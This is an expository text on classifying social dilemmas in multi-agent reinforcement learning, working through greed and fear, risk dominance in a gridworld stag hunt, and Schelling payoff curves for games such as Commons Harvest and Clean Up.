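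The two drivers have different roles, so one may face a dilemma when the other does not. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by giving each player its own R, S, T and P and checking the conditions for each player. In one of its examples, a suspect in the prisoner's dilemma has a previous conviction that adds five years to every possible sentence. Greed and fear are still 1 for both suspects, because the extra five years cancel out in each subtraction.

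Averaging the two players' entries is sometimes safe, but it can also misclassify the game. Suppose player 1 has greed of 3 and fear of −1, and player 2 has greed of −1 and fear of 3. Both averages are 1, which would indicate a prisoner's dilemma, though neither player faces one. This game would not be a social dilemma under the conditions of Demir and colleagues, which require both players to have greed or both to have fear.

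### How strong each motive is

A point's distance from the horizontal axis measures greed, and its distance from the vertical axis measures fear. Evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population when they earn more than others, uses the same two quantities but writes greed (T − R) as D_g and fear (P − S) as D_r. Ito and Tanimoto call D_g the gamble-intending dilemma, because players try to exploit each other, and D_r the risk-averting dilemma, because players try to avoid being exploited.

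Raw distances depend on the units of reward. If a designer makes every apple worth 2 instead of 1, and the agents behave as before, both distances double even though the choice between cooperating and defecting is the same. Ito and Tanimoto also use scaled versions, which divide each difference by the gain from mutual cooperation:

D_g′ = (T − R) / (R − P)  and  D_r′ = (P − S) / (R − P)

A scaled greed of 0.5 means that a player who exploits a cooperator gains, over mutual cooperation, half of what mutual cooperation adds over mutual defection. Scaling makes it possible to compare Gathering, where returns are counts of apples, with a game that measures returns in different units.

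Scaling also makes the remaining dilemma conditions visible on the plane. When R > P, the condition R > S becomes D_r′ > −1, and 2R > T + S becomes D_g′ < 1 + D_r′. For example, a game of chicken with a scaled fear of −0.5 meets the second condition only if its scaled greed is below 0.5. At 0.5 or above, two players would do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by always cooperating.

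Theorists often set R to 1 and P to 0, so that D_g and D_r describe the whole game. *Risk-Dominant Equilibrium in Quantum Prisoner's Dilemma* (2024) does this, as do Weng and Lee (2026) in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The signs of the two parameters determine the type of game, while their relative size shows only which motive is stronger. When both are above zero, defection is the best reply to either action and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Weng and Lee vary both parameters between 0 and 1, so their games are prisoner's dilemmas whenever neither parameter is zero, although they describe games with more fear than greed as having the characteristics of a stag hunt and games with more greed than fear as resembling chicken.

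The two strengths also determine how much cooperation a player must expect before cooperating pays. If a partner cooperates with probability x, a cooperator earns xR + (1 − x)S on average and a defector earns xT + (1 − x)P. The two are equal at

x* = D_r / (D_r − D_g)

In a stag hunt, cooperating has the higher payoff when x is above x*, and defecting does when x is below it. In chicken the reverse is true, so a population drifts back towards x* from either side. In the standard versions of both games that Leibo and colleagues give, x* is one half.

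### A worked case: the gridworld stag hunt

Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, applied the procedure to a five-by-five grid containing two agents, a stag and two plants. Each agent can see where everything is, and at every step it moves one square or stays still. If both agents are on the stag's square, each earns 25. An agent that meets the stag alone loses 1, and an agent that reaches a plant earns 2. An agent freezes after its first reward, and the episode ends when both have received one.

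An agent's return for an episode is therefore 25, 2 or −1. If hunters always hunted and foragers always foraged, R would be 25, S would be −1, and T and P would both be 2. Greed would be −23 and fear would be 3, so the game would be a stag hunt. Trained agents do not follow these strategies perfectly, so their payoffs must be estimated from matches.

Yasir and colleagues made eight variants by changing three settings: whether the agents' starting positions are fixed or random, whether the stag's starting position is fixed or random, and whether the stag follows the nearest agent or wanders at random. A three-letter label gives the settings in that order. In FFR, for example, both starting positions are fixed and the stag wanders at random. A final F means the stag follows the nearest agent.

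Each agent learned from its own reward, using proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that changes a policy in small steps towards actions that turned out better than expected. Each variant had five training runs of 1,000 iterations, each 4,000 time steps long. A pair would earn 50 per episode by always hunting together and 4 by always foraging. In five variants the average reward rose well above 4, though never consistently to 50, so the agents were hunting together in some episodes. In FFR, RFR and RRR it rarely exceeded 4, so the agents had settled on foraging.

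This left Yasir and colleagues with plenty of defectors for those three variants but no cooperators, so they trained cooperators with a two-stage curriculum. For the first 500 iterations, plants gave no reward and every time step carried a penalty of 0.5, so agents could get a positive reward only by hunting together. For the next 500, they restored the original rewards and removed the penalty. The agents kept hunting often enough to earn far more reward than foragers.

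They then matched policies from ordinary training with policies from the curriculum and averaged the rewards over 5,000 episodes. These are the results for FFR, with player 1's average first in each cell:

| | Player 2 hunts | Player 2 forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 hunts** | 15.29, 15.26 | 0.49, 1.88 |
| **Player 1 forages** | 2.02, 0.24 | 1.98, 1.99 |

Averaging the two players' entries gives the four payoffs:

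- R = (15.29 + 15.26) / 2 ≈ 15.28
- S = (0.49 + 0.24) / 2 ≈ 0.37
- T = (2.02 + 1.88) / 2 = 1.95
- P = (1.98 + 1.99) / 2 ≈ 1.99

R is larger than both P and S, and 2R (about 30.6) is larger than T + S (about 2.3). Greed is 1.95 − 15.28, or about −13.3, so an agent whose partner hunts does much worse by foraging. Fear is 1.99 − 0.37, or about 1.6, so an agent whose partner forages does better by foraging too. FFR is a stag hunt because fear is positive and greed is negative.

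The two players' entries differ slightly, but both players face a stag hunt. Player 1 has greed of −13.27 and fear of 1.49, and player 2 has greed of −13.38 and fear of 1.75. The largest relative gap is in S, where player 1 earned 0.49 and player 2 earned 0.24. A lone hunter's reward is nearly always 2 or −1, so over 5,000 episodes chance would shift its average by only about 0.02. The gap therefore probably comes from differences between the two trained hunters.

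Yasir and colleagues report that their tables fit a definition of the stag hunt in which T is at least as large as P, but Player 2's entries in FFR do not, since T is 1.88 and P is 1.99. The game still counts as a stag hunt under the conditions of Leibo and colleagues, which allow T to be below P, but not under the stricter definition of Fatima and colleagues.

The same arithmetic gives a stag hunt in all three variants:

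| Variant | R | S | T | P | Greed | Fear | x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFR | 15.28 | 0.37 | 1.95 | 1.99 | −13.3 | 1.6 | 11% |
| RFR | 10.79 | 0.52 | 1.92 | 1.91 | −8.9 | 1.4 | 14% |
| RRR | 8.38 | 0.38 | 1.92 | 1.91 | −6.5 | 1.5 | 19% |

R is well below 25 everywhere because the cooperators often fail to catch the stag together. The only possible rewards are 25, 2 and −1, so an average of 15.28 means that they caught it together in 58% to 63% of episodes. In RRR the share was only 28% to 36%. The lone hunter's payoff is also higher than the rules suggest. An agent that always met the stag alone would average −1, but the supposed hunters averaged about 0.4, so they must have ended up on a plant in nearly half of these episodes. The table therefore compares agents that hunt some of the time with agents that almost never do. More skilful hunters would raise R and move the point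 further from the horizontal axis, deeper into the stag hunt quadrant.

### Whether foraging is the risk-dominant equilibrium

A stag hunt has two pure equilibria, so classifying a game as a stag hunt does not determine which one the players will reach. Yasir and colleagues conclude that their agents converged to the "risk-dominant" equilibrium, by which they mean mutual foraging, but the measured payoffs do not fit the precise definition of that term.

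The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced risk dominance to compare equilibria. For each equilibrium, they multiply the amounts the two players would each lose by switching alone. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. If the players have identical payoffs, comparing one player's loss at each equilibrium is enough. A player who abandons mutual hunting loses R − T, and a player who abandons mutual foraging loses P − S.

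In FFR, a player loses about 13.3 by deviating alone from mutual hunting (R − T) and about 1.6 by deviating alone from mutual foraging (P − S). Multiplying the two players' losses gives about 178 for hunting (13.27 × 13.38) and 2.6 for foraging (1.49 × 1.75), so hunting is risk-dominant by a wide margin. The same holds in RFR, where the losses are about 8.9 and 1.4, and in RRR, where they are about 6.5 and 1.5.

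For identical players, an equivalent test is whether hunting earns more on average than foraging when the partner is equally likely to do either. In FFR, hunting would earn 7.8 on average and foraging just under 2. Hunting is risk-dominant when x* is below one half, and in all three variants x* is below one fifth.

Either equilibrium of a stag hunt can be risk-dominant, as van Damme and Carlsson (1993) explain in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*. In their two-player version, the risky action yields 1 if both players choose it and 0 if only one does, while the safe action always yields x. The safe equilibrium is risk-dominant only when x is above one half. They illustrate the danger of the risky action with a bet that wins $10,000 if a stranger accepts the same bet and loses $90,000 if the stranger declines. Accepting makes sense only if the player is at least 90% sure the stranger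 will accept, so declining is risk-dominant. In the gridworld, hunting is risk-dominant under the official rewards. Foraging would become risk-dominant only if a plant were worth more than 12 instead of 2, or if the penalty for meeting the stag alone were more than 21 instead of 1.

The mistaken label may come from *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017), whose gridworld game Yasir and colleagues adapted. The paper introduces "risk-dominant" as the name of the foraging equilibrium in any stag hunt. A footnote gives the actual test but reverses it, so that hunting counts as risk-dominant when x* is above one half. The footnote then correctly describes the risk-dominant equilibrium as the one that learners reach from a wider range of starting beliefs.

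*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) still uses the term "risk-dominant" loosely, applying it to mutual hare hunting in a game where R is 4, S is 0, and T and P are both 2. A player who deviates alone from either equilibrium in that game loses 2, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant. The standard stag hunt of Leibo and colleagues is also a tie, with both losses equal to 1.

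### A stag hunt in which hunting is hard to learn

The label matters because it affects how we explain the agents' behavior. If foraging were risk-dominant, we could say that the agents foraged because they could not rely on their partners. Peysakhovich and Lerer cite work in evolutionary game theory showing that large populations with rare mutations end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium. By that standard, the agents in FFR, RFR and RRR should have learned to hunt, and their failure to learn it needs another explanation.

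In an appendix experiment, Yasir and colleagues trained a single policy that controlled both agents and received their combined reward. Sending both agents to the stag would have earned 50 instead of 4, with no risk that a separate partner would choose differently, but the policy got stuck in the same three variants. Its training was unreliable, since results also varied widely between runs in the easier variants, even with all settings fixed. Still, its failure shows that agents can miss the hunting strategy without any conflict of interest or doubt about a partner.

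The likely obstacle is that untrained agents almost never experience a successful hunt. If a partner wandered evenly over the 25 squares, it would be on the stag's square about 4% of the time. Stepping onto the stag would then earn 0.04 on average, compared with 2 for stepping onto a plant. Under the official rewards, hunting beats foraging only when the partner joins in more than about 12% of the time. An agent that learns from this early experience will come to avoid the stag, which gives its partner even less reason to approach it. In a version of Peysakhovich and Lerer's game where the stag runs away, agents similarly never learned to hunt, because they were unlikely to step on the stag together while exploring.

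Yasir and colleagues tested other explanations. They tuned the algorithm's settings, including a bonus for trying varied actions, and trained for longer, but the agents still foraged after 12,000 iterations. The curriculum's success shows that the agents could hunt in these variants and could see enough to do so. Impatience is also an unlikely cause. At the discount factor of 0.99 used in the main experiments, a reward of 25 is worth more than an immediate 2 unless it is over 250 steps away, which is a very long time on a five-by-five grid.

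Yasir and colleagues attribute the foraging to the complexity of the environment, which they measure by how many of the three settings are random. That count doesn't capture what makes hunting hard to discover in some combinations of settings. Agents failed in FFR, which has one random setting, but learned to hunt in FRR and RRF, which have two. Random stag movement doesn't fully explain the failures either, since the stag wanders at random in all three variants where agents failed but also in FRR.

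They also conclude that environments with the same matrix game can lead agents to very different strategies. This is plausible, since the rewards are identical in all eight variants, but they measured payoff tables only for the three variants where agents foraged. For the other five, we can only infer from the rules whether they are stag hunts and how strong fear is in them.

Behaviour alone would have been a poor guide to the game in FFR, RFR and RRR, because agents that forage in every run look like agents in a prisoner's dilemma. Yasir and colleagues could tell the games apart only because they had created hunters by other means and could measure what a forager earns against a hunter. In a prisoner's dilemma, agents that learned to cooperate under special rewards would gain by defecting once the ordinary rewards returned. In these three variants, however, an agent whose partner hunts loses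 by switching to foraging. The agents from the curriculum were still hunting together in many episodes after 500 iterations on the ordinary rewards.

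## Payoff curves for more than two players

Four average payoffs are enough to classify a two-player game. Clean Up and Commons Harvest usually have five or seven players. If each of N players can cooperate or defect, the payoff table has 2^N cells with N payoffs in each, for a total of 160 payoffs with five players and 896 with seven. Hughes and colleagues call such a table "unwieldy" because it becomes a tensor, an array with a separate dimension for each player. They instead use a Schelling diagram, whose two curves show what an agent earns by cooperating and by defecting, depending on how many of the others cooperate.

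### From a table to two curves

The diagram is named after the economist Thomas Schelling, whose *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) analysed either-or choices that affect other people, such as whether to get vaccinated. A person choosing alongside n others faces 2^n possible combinations of the others' choices. But if everyone is in the same position, and only the number of people choosing each way matters, there are n + 1 cases, and two curves can show the payoffs in all of them, one for each option the person has.

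In an N-player game, let x be the number of an agent's co-players who cooperate, from 0 to N − 1. C(x) is the agent's average return if it cooperates too, and D(x) is its average return if it defects. For five players, these curves have ten values, whereas the full payoff table has 160. With two players, the curves contain the four familiar payoffs, where C(1) is R, C(0) is S, D(1) is T and D(0) is P.

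This simplification leaves out which players cooperate and where they are. Schelling gives an example where both matter. Everyone has a 60-watt bulb and needs 100 watts to read, and a neighbour's bulb is worth half as much as one's own. If people sit in a circle with all the lights on, each gets 60 + 30 + 30 = 120 watts. If they sit in a line, the two people at the ends have only one neighbour each and get 90 watts. They can't read, so they switch off their lights. Their neighbours then have too little light and switch off too, and this continues along the line until all the lights are out.

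Position can matter in a grid world too. A restrained agent in Commons Harvest may do well if it has a patch to itself and badly if defectors surround it. C(x) averages over such arrangements, so it may not describe any of them closely.

### Estimating the curves

Let R_c(k) be the average return of the cooperators in a group with k cooperators in total, and R_d(k) the average return of the defectors in the same group. To estimate the curves, researchers:

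1. Choose cooperating and defecting policies and keep them fixed.
2. Form a group of k cooperators and N − k defectors for every k from 0 to N, which gives N + 1 mixes.
3. Play many episodes of each mix, rotating the positions of the cooperators.
4. Average the returns of each kind of agent in each mix to get R_c(k) and R_d(k).
5. Plot C(x) = R_c(x + 1) and D(x) = R_d(x) against x.

The fifth step needs x + 1 because an agent that cooperates alongside x cooperating co-players brings the group's total to x + 1 cooperators. If the agent defects, the group has only x.

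As in two-player matches, running more episodes doesn't make up for testing too few different policies. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* averages payoffs over 225 episodes for each mix of cooperators and defectors, but takes all its cooperators from one training run and all its defectors from another.

Each mix also needs enough runs to cover the positions cooperators can take. Guo and colleagues ran each mix three times in OpenSocialJax, which was too few to try every arrangement, since one cooperator can take any of five positions and two can occupy ten different pairs.

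The payoff curves have a gap wherever researchers can't obtain a particular mix of cooperators and defectors. Three water-management algorithms never produced four cooperators under individual reward, so Pretorius and colleagues had no value for C(3), the payoff for mutual cooperation. Without it, nobody can check whether that payoff is higher than the one for mutual defection. Sparse data can also make an estimate look more precise than it is. For independent learners, the payoff of a lone cooperator never changed when the researchers resampled the recorded matches, but only because those matches varied so little.

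### Equilibria, externalities and the best total

In a group with k cooperators, each cooperator has k − 1 cooperating co-players and each defector has k. The group is in equilibrium if no agent gains by switching alone:

C(k − 1) ≥ D(k − 1)  and  D(k) ≥ C(k)

The first inequality means that no cooperator gains by defecting, and the second means that no defector gains by cooperating. If nobody cooperates, only the second applies, and if everybody does, only the first applies. An equilibrium with both kinds of agent therefore lies where the curves cross, with C higher at k − 1 and D higher at k.

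The gap between the curves also shows whether the number of cooperators will tend to fall or rise. Agents have a reason to stop cooperating where D is higher and to start where C is higher. Hughes and colleagues describe this incentive as pressure on the number of cooperators.

The slopes show externalities, the effects of one agent's choice on the others. If both curves rise, an additional cooperator helps all the others, whatever they chose. Schelling calls an externality contingent when its direction depends on the recipient's choice. For example, a driver who moves from one highway to another helps the drivers who stay on the first and slows those on the second, so the curves for the two highways slope in opposite directions.

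The group's total return with k cooperators is

W(k) = k × C(k − 1) + (N − k) × D(k)

The two terms come from different values of x because a cooperator is not one of its own co-players. The difference hardly matters in a large population, but it can change the answer considerably in a group of five.

The total payoff is not always highest when everyone cooperates. Schelling points out that the best number of people to vaccinate against smallpox is probably less than the whole population, because every vaccination carries some risk and the last few add little protection.

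Schelling also looks for the smallest number of cooperators, k, at which each cooperator does better than if everybody defected, meaning C(k − 1) > D(0). If the total payoff peaks with fewer than k cooperators, those cooperators are worse off at the peak than under universal defection, unless the other players compensate them.

### The conditions for an N-player dilemma

Hughes and colleagues define an N-player sequential social dilemma by three conditions:

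1. R_c(N) > R_d(0): agents prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
2. R_c(N) > R_c(0): agents prefer mutual cooperation to being exploited by defectors.
3. Fear, greed or both. Fear means that R_d(i) > R_c(i) for sufficiently small i, and greed means that R_d(i) > R_c(i) for sufficiently large i.

If i is the total number of cooperators, as in the definition of R_c and R_d, the third condition compares two agents in the same group. It tests whether defectors earn more than the cooperators in their group, but not whether a cooperator would gain by defecting. A cooperator that switches leaves the group with one fewer cooperator, which may lower everyone's return, including its own. An agent with x cooperating co-players gains by defecting when R_d(x) is greater than R_c(x + 1).

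The second condition has a related problem, because R_c(0) would be the average return of cooperators in a group with none. An agent that cooperates while everyone else defects receives R_c(1).

The literal reading can badly misclassify two-player games. The only group that contains both kinds of agent has one cooperator, so the tests for fear and greed both reduce to T > S. Suppose R is 4, T is 3, S is 2 and P is 1. Cooperating is the best reply to either move, so there is no dilemma, but the game would count as having both fear and greed because T is above S.

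Hughes and colleagues evidently mean i to count co-players. Their diagram plots R_c(ℓ + 1) and R_d(ℓ), where ℓ is the number of co-players who cooperate. Their supplement also gives the greed in chicken as R_d(1) > R_c(1), which matches T > R only if the 1 refers to a co-player. With C and D, the conditions become:

1. C(N − 1) > D(0)
2. C(N − 1) > C(0)
3. D(x) > C(x) for small x (fear), for large x (greed), or for both

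"Sufficiently small" can mean x = 0 alone, and "sufficiently large" can mean x = N − 1 alone. All three conditions can therefore be checked at the ends of the curves, and the middle can take any shape. None of the conditions corresponds to the two-player condition 2R > T + S, so a game can qualify even if the group would earn more with some agents defecting than with all cooperating.

Pretorius and colleagues avoid the trap in their third condition, but their second still contains R_c(0). The third condition requires R_d(n − 1) > R_c(n), which is D(x) > C(x) with x = n − 1. It has to hold from n = 1 up to some number, from some number up to N, or both, so it covers fear and greed in one test. They merged the two because they thought the names would anthropomorphise a control system. The test can detect a dilemma, but on its own it can't tell a stag hunt from chicken.

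In OpenSocialJax, Guo and colleagues repeat the conditions with matching indices in the main text, but in the appendix they define C(x) and D(x) as above and use them correctly. For example, they test for fear by comparing the payoff of a lone cooperator among defectors with that of a defector in a group where everyone defects.

### What the horizontal axis counts

Some diagrams put the number of cooperating co-players on the horizontal axis, and others put the total number of cooperators. An agent's payoffs from cooperating and defecting line up vertically in the first kind but are one step apart in the second, because defecting lowers the total by one. To see from the second kind whether one of three cooperators would gain by defecting, a reader has to compare the cooperators' curve at 3 with the defectors' curve at 2.

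Pretorius and colleagues publish both versions. They prefer the version that uses the total for marking what each kind of agent earns at an equilibrium, but note that the co-player version makes it easier to see which choice is better.

Mixing up the two conventions can lead to a false claim that one choice is dominant, meaning better whatever the others do. Perolat and colleagues plot payoffs for agents that tag others and agents that don't, and conclude that tagging is dominant because taggers earn more for every number of non-taggers. They describe the non-taggers' curve in terms of the number of other players, which would support that conclusion. But the axis runs up to N non-taggers, the whole group, which suggests that the count includes the player whose payoff is shown. In that case the diagram compares taggers and non-taggers within the same group, and dominance doesn't follow. Tagging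 may still be dominant, but checking this would require shifting one curve by a step.

### Which dilemma the curves describe

If the first two conditions hold, the order of the curves gives the closest two-player counterpart:

| Order of the curves | Fear | Greed | Equilibria | Two-player counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D above C throughout | Yes | Yes | Nobody cooperates | Prisoner's dilemma |
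| C above D at first, then D above C | No | Yes | Some cooperate and some defect | Chicken |
| D above C at first, then C above D | Yes | No | Nobody cooperates, or everybody does | Stag hunt |
| C above D throughout | No | No | Everybody cooperates | None, since there is no dilemma |
| Several crossings | If D starts higher | If D ends higher | Often several | None |

Carrying a tow cable, another of Schelling's examples, resembles chicken. A cable is useful when few other drivers have one, but two cables are usually no better than one, so drivers stop buying them once enough others carry them. Carrying a visible weapon can resemble a stag hunt, with going unarmed as the cooperative choice. Someone may want a weapon if everybody else has one and prefer to go without if nobody does. The point where the payoff curves cross is then a tipping point, and if more people than that are armed, nobody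 has a reason to disarm alone.

A group of cooperators can be worth forming even if it is too small to reach the tipping point. If both curves rise, its members may earn more than they would if everyone defected, although each would earn still more by defecting. Schelling describes this as an element of the prisoner's dilemma within a game with two equilibria.

The title of Schelling's article refers to ice hockey players, most of whom played without helmets at the time. One told *Newsweek* that going without a helmet was foolish, that he did it because the others did, and that nobody would mind a league rule requiring helmets. This behaviour fits more than one diagram. If a helmet puts its wearer at a disadvantage however many others wear one, the D curve is above the C curve throughout, and players would take their helmets off as soon as the league dropped the rule. If the main drawback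 is ridicule, which disappears once everyone wears a helmet, the curves cross, and players would keep their helmets on without the rule.

Schelling therefore considers the prisoner's dilemma less distinctive in large groups than with two players. Many pairs of payoff curves lead people to an outcome that they would all like to leave. In practice, the important difference is whether the better outcome would sustain itself once people reached it, as in a stag hunt, or would need continuing enforcement.

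Schelling's definition of a multi-person prisoner's dilemma also requires more than D lying above C throughout. Neither curve may fall as x grows, and some number of cooperators must do better than they would under universal defection. If D is above C throughout but C starts below D(0) and slopes downward, no group of cooperators can do better than under universal defection, so none would form voluntarily. The total payoff may still peak with some agents cooperating, but only the defectors gain.

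When the payoff curves cross several times, their ends are a poor guide to the game. Schelling gives the example of a committee meeting. Going is pointless if there will be no quorum, worthwhile if one more person might make a difference, and unnecessary if the room will be full anyway. The curve for staying away (D) is therefore higher at both ends, and the curve for attending (C) is higher in the middle.

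In the opposite pattern, C is higher at both ends and D is higher in the middle. The game then has neither fear nor greed at the ends, so it fails the third condition of Hughes and colleagues. A group could still get stuck at an equilibrium with only a few cooperators, even if everyone would be better off if all of them cooperated.

### An invented example: three contributors out of five

In a hypothetical game, five players each decide whether to contribute to a shared project. If at least three contribute, the project succeeds and all five receive 10, including those who did not contribute. Contributing costs 3 whether or not the project succeeds.

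| Co-players who contribute (x) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C(x): contribute | −3 | −3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| D(x): do not contribute | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| D(x) − C(x) | 3 | 3 | −7 | 3 | 3 |

A player's contribution changes the outcome only when exactly two others contribute, in which case it raises the outcome from 0 to 7. Otherwise, contributing only lowers the player's own payoff.

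There are two equilibria, one with no contributors and one with three. If nobody contributes, a player who starts contributing loses 3. If three players contribute, any of them would fall from 7 to 0 by stopping, and either of the other two would fall from 10 to 7 by joining. No other number is stable. With four or five contributors, any one of them can gain 3 by stopping. With two, either contributor would gain 3 by stopping, but any non-contributor would gain 7 by joining, so the result depends on who moves first.

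The game meets the conditions of Hughes and colleagues. Mutual cooperation gives each player 7, compared with 0 for mutual defection and −3 for contributing alone. Fear holds because D(0) is 3 above C(0), and greed holds because D(4) is 3 above C(4). A two-player game with both fear and greed would be a prisoner's dilemma, but this game is not, because defection is not dominant. When two others contribute, a player does better by contributing too.

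A reader who took the indices literally and compared R_d(i) with R_c(i) would wrongly conclude that defecting always gives the higher payoff. Contributors and non-contributors in the same group receive the same benefit, but only contributors have 3 deducted for contributing. Non-contributors are therefore ahead by exactly 3 in every mixed group, including the group of three contributors that nobody wants to leave.

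The total return is also highest at the equilibrium with three contributors:

| Contributors in total (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total return W(k) | 0 | −3 | −6 | 41 | 38 | 35 |

This game therefore needs a different remedy from a prisoner's dilemma. The players need a way to get from zero contributors to three and to decide who contributes, since everyone would rather be one of the two who receive 10. Once three players have agreed to contribute, nobody has to enforce the agreement. If the game is repeated, the players can take turns. Each would then contribute in three rounds out of five and average 8.2 per round, compared with 7 if all five always contributed.

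### A stricter definition

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* uses a definition that excludes the threshold game. It requires that:

1. the group's total return rises whenever an agent switches from defecting to cooperating, whatever the others do;
2. each agent would be better off defecting in at least one situation;
3. every agent prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

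The threshold game meets the second and third requirements but fails the first. The total payoff rises only when the number of contributors goes from two to three, and falls at the other four steps. The paper rejects one of its test environments for a similar reason, since the total return was highest with one defector.

The first requirement fits the paper's purpose, which is to find how much of their rewards agents must share before they all prefer to cooperate. If every additional cooperator raises the total, agents that share everything equally will always want to cooperate. In the threshold game, however, the first contribution lowers the total from 0 to −3, so even agents that shared all their rewards would have no reason to make it and could remain at zero despite having no conflict of interest.

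The second requirement is looser than requiring fear or greed because the reason to defect may appear anywhere along the curves. A game in which D is above C only in the middle could therefore qualify, although Hughes and colleagues' conditions would exclude it.

With two players, the first requirement becomes 2R > T + S > 2P. The left half is the familiar condition that players earn more by cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other. The right half adds that a lone cooperator must raise the pair's total above what two defectors earn. The standard payoffs for prisoner's dilemma, chicken and stag hunt all satisfy the right half, but some measured stag hunts do not. In the gridworld variant FFR, a hunter and a forager earned about 2.3 in total, while two foragers earned about 4.0, because a hunter without a partner often wastes its effort. FFR is a stag hunt under the conditions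 of Hughes and colleagues, but it is not a social dilemma under the stricter definition.

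## What payoff curves show in Commons Harvest, Clean Up and similar environments

Researchers have measured payoff curves for Commons Harvest and Clean Up several times since 2018, using different maps, group sizes and policies. They all conclude that both games are social dilemmas, but they disagree about the type. Two studies classify Commons Harvest as a prisoner's dilemma, and a third classifies it as a stag hunt. Every study that identifies a motive for defecting in Clean Up finds that it is greed, which makes the game most like chicken. Another game, Externality Mushrooms, looks like a stag hunt in one study but does not meet the criteria for a social dilemma in another.

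Willis, Du and colleagues measured all three games in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, as did Guo and colleagues in SocialJax. In OpenSocialJax, Guo and colleagues built versions of Commons Harvest and Clean Up for language models, called OpenHarvest and OpenCleanup.

| Game and study | Agents | Cooperators / defectors | Episodes per mix | Curves | Closest two-player game |
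|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest, Hughes and colleagues | 5 | Barred from sparse apples / unrestricted | Not stated | Meet the dilemma conditions | Not stated |
| Commons Harvest, Willis and colleagues | 7 | Partly shared reward / individual reward | 225 | D above C throughout | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Commons Harvest (open map), SocialJax | 7 | Common reward / individual reward | 30 | D above C if some others defect, C above D if none do | Stag hunt |
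| OpenHarvest, OpenSocialJax | 5 | Group-minded / selfish instructions | 3 runs of 5 trials | D above C throughout | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Clean Up, Hughes and colleagues | 5 | Small group reward / unable to clean | Not stated | D above C when all others cooperate | Chicken |
| Clean Up, Willis and colleagues | 7 | Partly shared reward / individual reward | 225 | Total jumps between one and two cooperators | Not stated |
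| Clean Up, SocialJax | 7 | Common reward / individual reward | 30 | D above C once enough others cooperate | Chicken |
| OpenCleanup, OpenSocialJax | 5 | Group-minded / selfish instructions | 3 runs of 5 trials | C above D if nobody else cooperates, D above C if all do | Chicken |
| Mushrooms, Willis and colleagues | 5 | Individual reward with / without a curriculum | 225 | C generally above D | None |
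| Mushrooms, SocialJax | 5 | Common reward / individual reward | 30 | D above C if some others defect, C above D if none do | Stag hunt |

### Commons Harvest

Hughes and colleagues drew the first diagram comparing restrained with unrestrained harvesters. They concluded that the game is a dilemma but did not classify it by fear and greed. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also uses Schelling diagrams to describe the incentives in Commons Harvest and Clean Up, and its versions of both games include the same fining beam.

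The earlier diagrams of taggers and non-taggers by Perolat and colleagues come from a commons game with twelve agents. Late in training, the group's total return was highest with seven non-taggers and five taggers. Tagging reduces harvesting, so some aggression helped preserve the apples. These curves show whether tagging raises an agent's return, not whether restraint in harvesting does.

In the version that Willis and colleagues used, seven agents share four large and two small apple patches for 2,000 steps. The defectors typically take the last apple in a patch, while the cooperators hold back more. An agent earned more by defecting however many of the others cooperated, so the game has both fear and greed. The group's total rose with every additional cooperator.

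Guo and colleagues also put seven agents on the open map in SocialJax, but they found fear without greed. When all six co-players cooperate, an agent does better by cooperating too. A single defector severely cuts the other agents' returns because it strips whole patches. The cooperators have learned to leave more apples uneaten, so they tend to hold back even when a defector is eating those apples.

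A lone defector raises its own return by eating apples that the others would have spared, but lowers it by destroying patches that would have fed it later. Greed is positive if the gain is larger, as in the results of Willis and colleagues, and negative if the loss is larger, as in SocialJax. The regrowth rule alone is not enough to predict which is larger.

SocialJax also has two walled versions of the game. In one, the apples are in two rooms with one entrance each, and it takes more than one defector to do severe harm. A defector that has emptied one room has to find and walk to the other's entrance, which gives the second room some protection. In the other version, each room has two entrances. Both versions show fear and no greed, like the open map.

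In OpenHarvest, selfish GPT-6-Luna agents did better than group-minded ones at every number of cooperating co-players. The gain from restraint may have been small because the agents were poor at managing the orchard. In Guo and colleagues' main experiments, which assigned no roles, no model kept the orchard alive for a full trial, and teams of GPT-6-Luna earned about as much as a script that eats every apple as soon as it can. If group-minded agents are no better at keeping patches alive, their restraint mostly leaves apples for others to eat, which makes defecting look better however many co-players cooperate.

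### Clean Up

The studies of Clean Up agree more closely because agents clearly gain by free-riding once the river is clean. They differ on what happens when few agents clean.

In Hughes and colleagues' version, the river starts dirty and defectors cannot clean it, so a group of five defectors eats nothing. A lone cleaner can do worse than those defectors only through fines, so the rules alone almost exclude fear. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), which reprints the diagram, notes that the game meets the first two conditions for a dilemma and that a defector among four cooperators earns more than a fifth cooperator would. The game therefore has greed without fear, as in chicken.

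OpenCleanup gives the same result even though its defectors can clean. A lone group-minded agent earned more than a selfish agent in an all-selfish group, since apples grow only if someone cleans. An agent whose four co-players were all group-minded did better by being selfish. A team of five different models showed a similar pattern. Claude Opus 5.5 did most of the cleaning and earned far less than it did among copies of itself, while the models that cleaned least gained the most.

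SocialJax's Clean Up also has greed, but Guo and colleagues report that apples grow there only if at least three of the seven agents cooperate. Suppose that agents earn nothing when fewer than three cooperate, which fits the return of zero for groups trained on individual reward. Then C(0), C(1), D(0), D(1) and D(2) are all zero. An agent gains nothing by being the first or second to clean, because apples grow only once a third joins.

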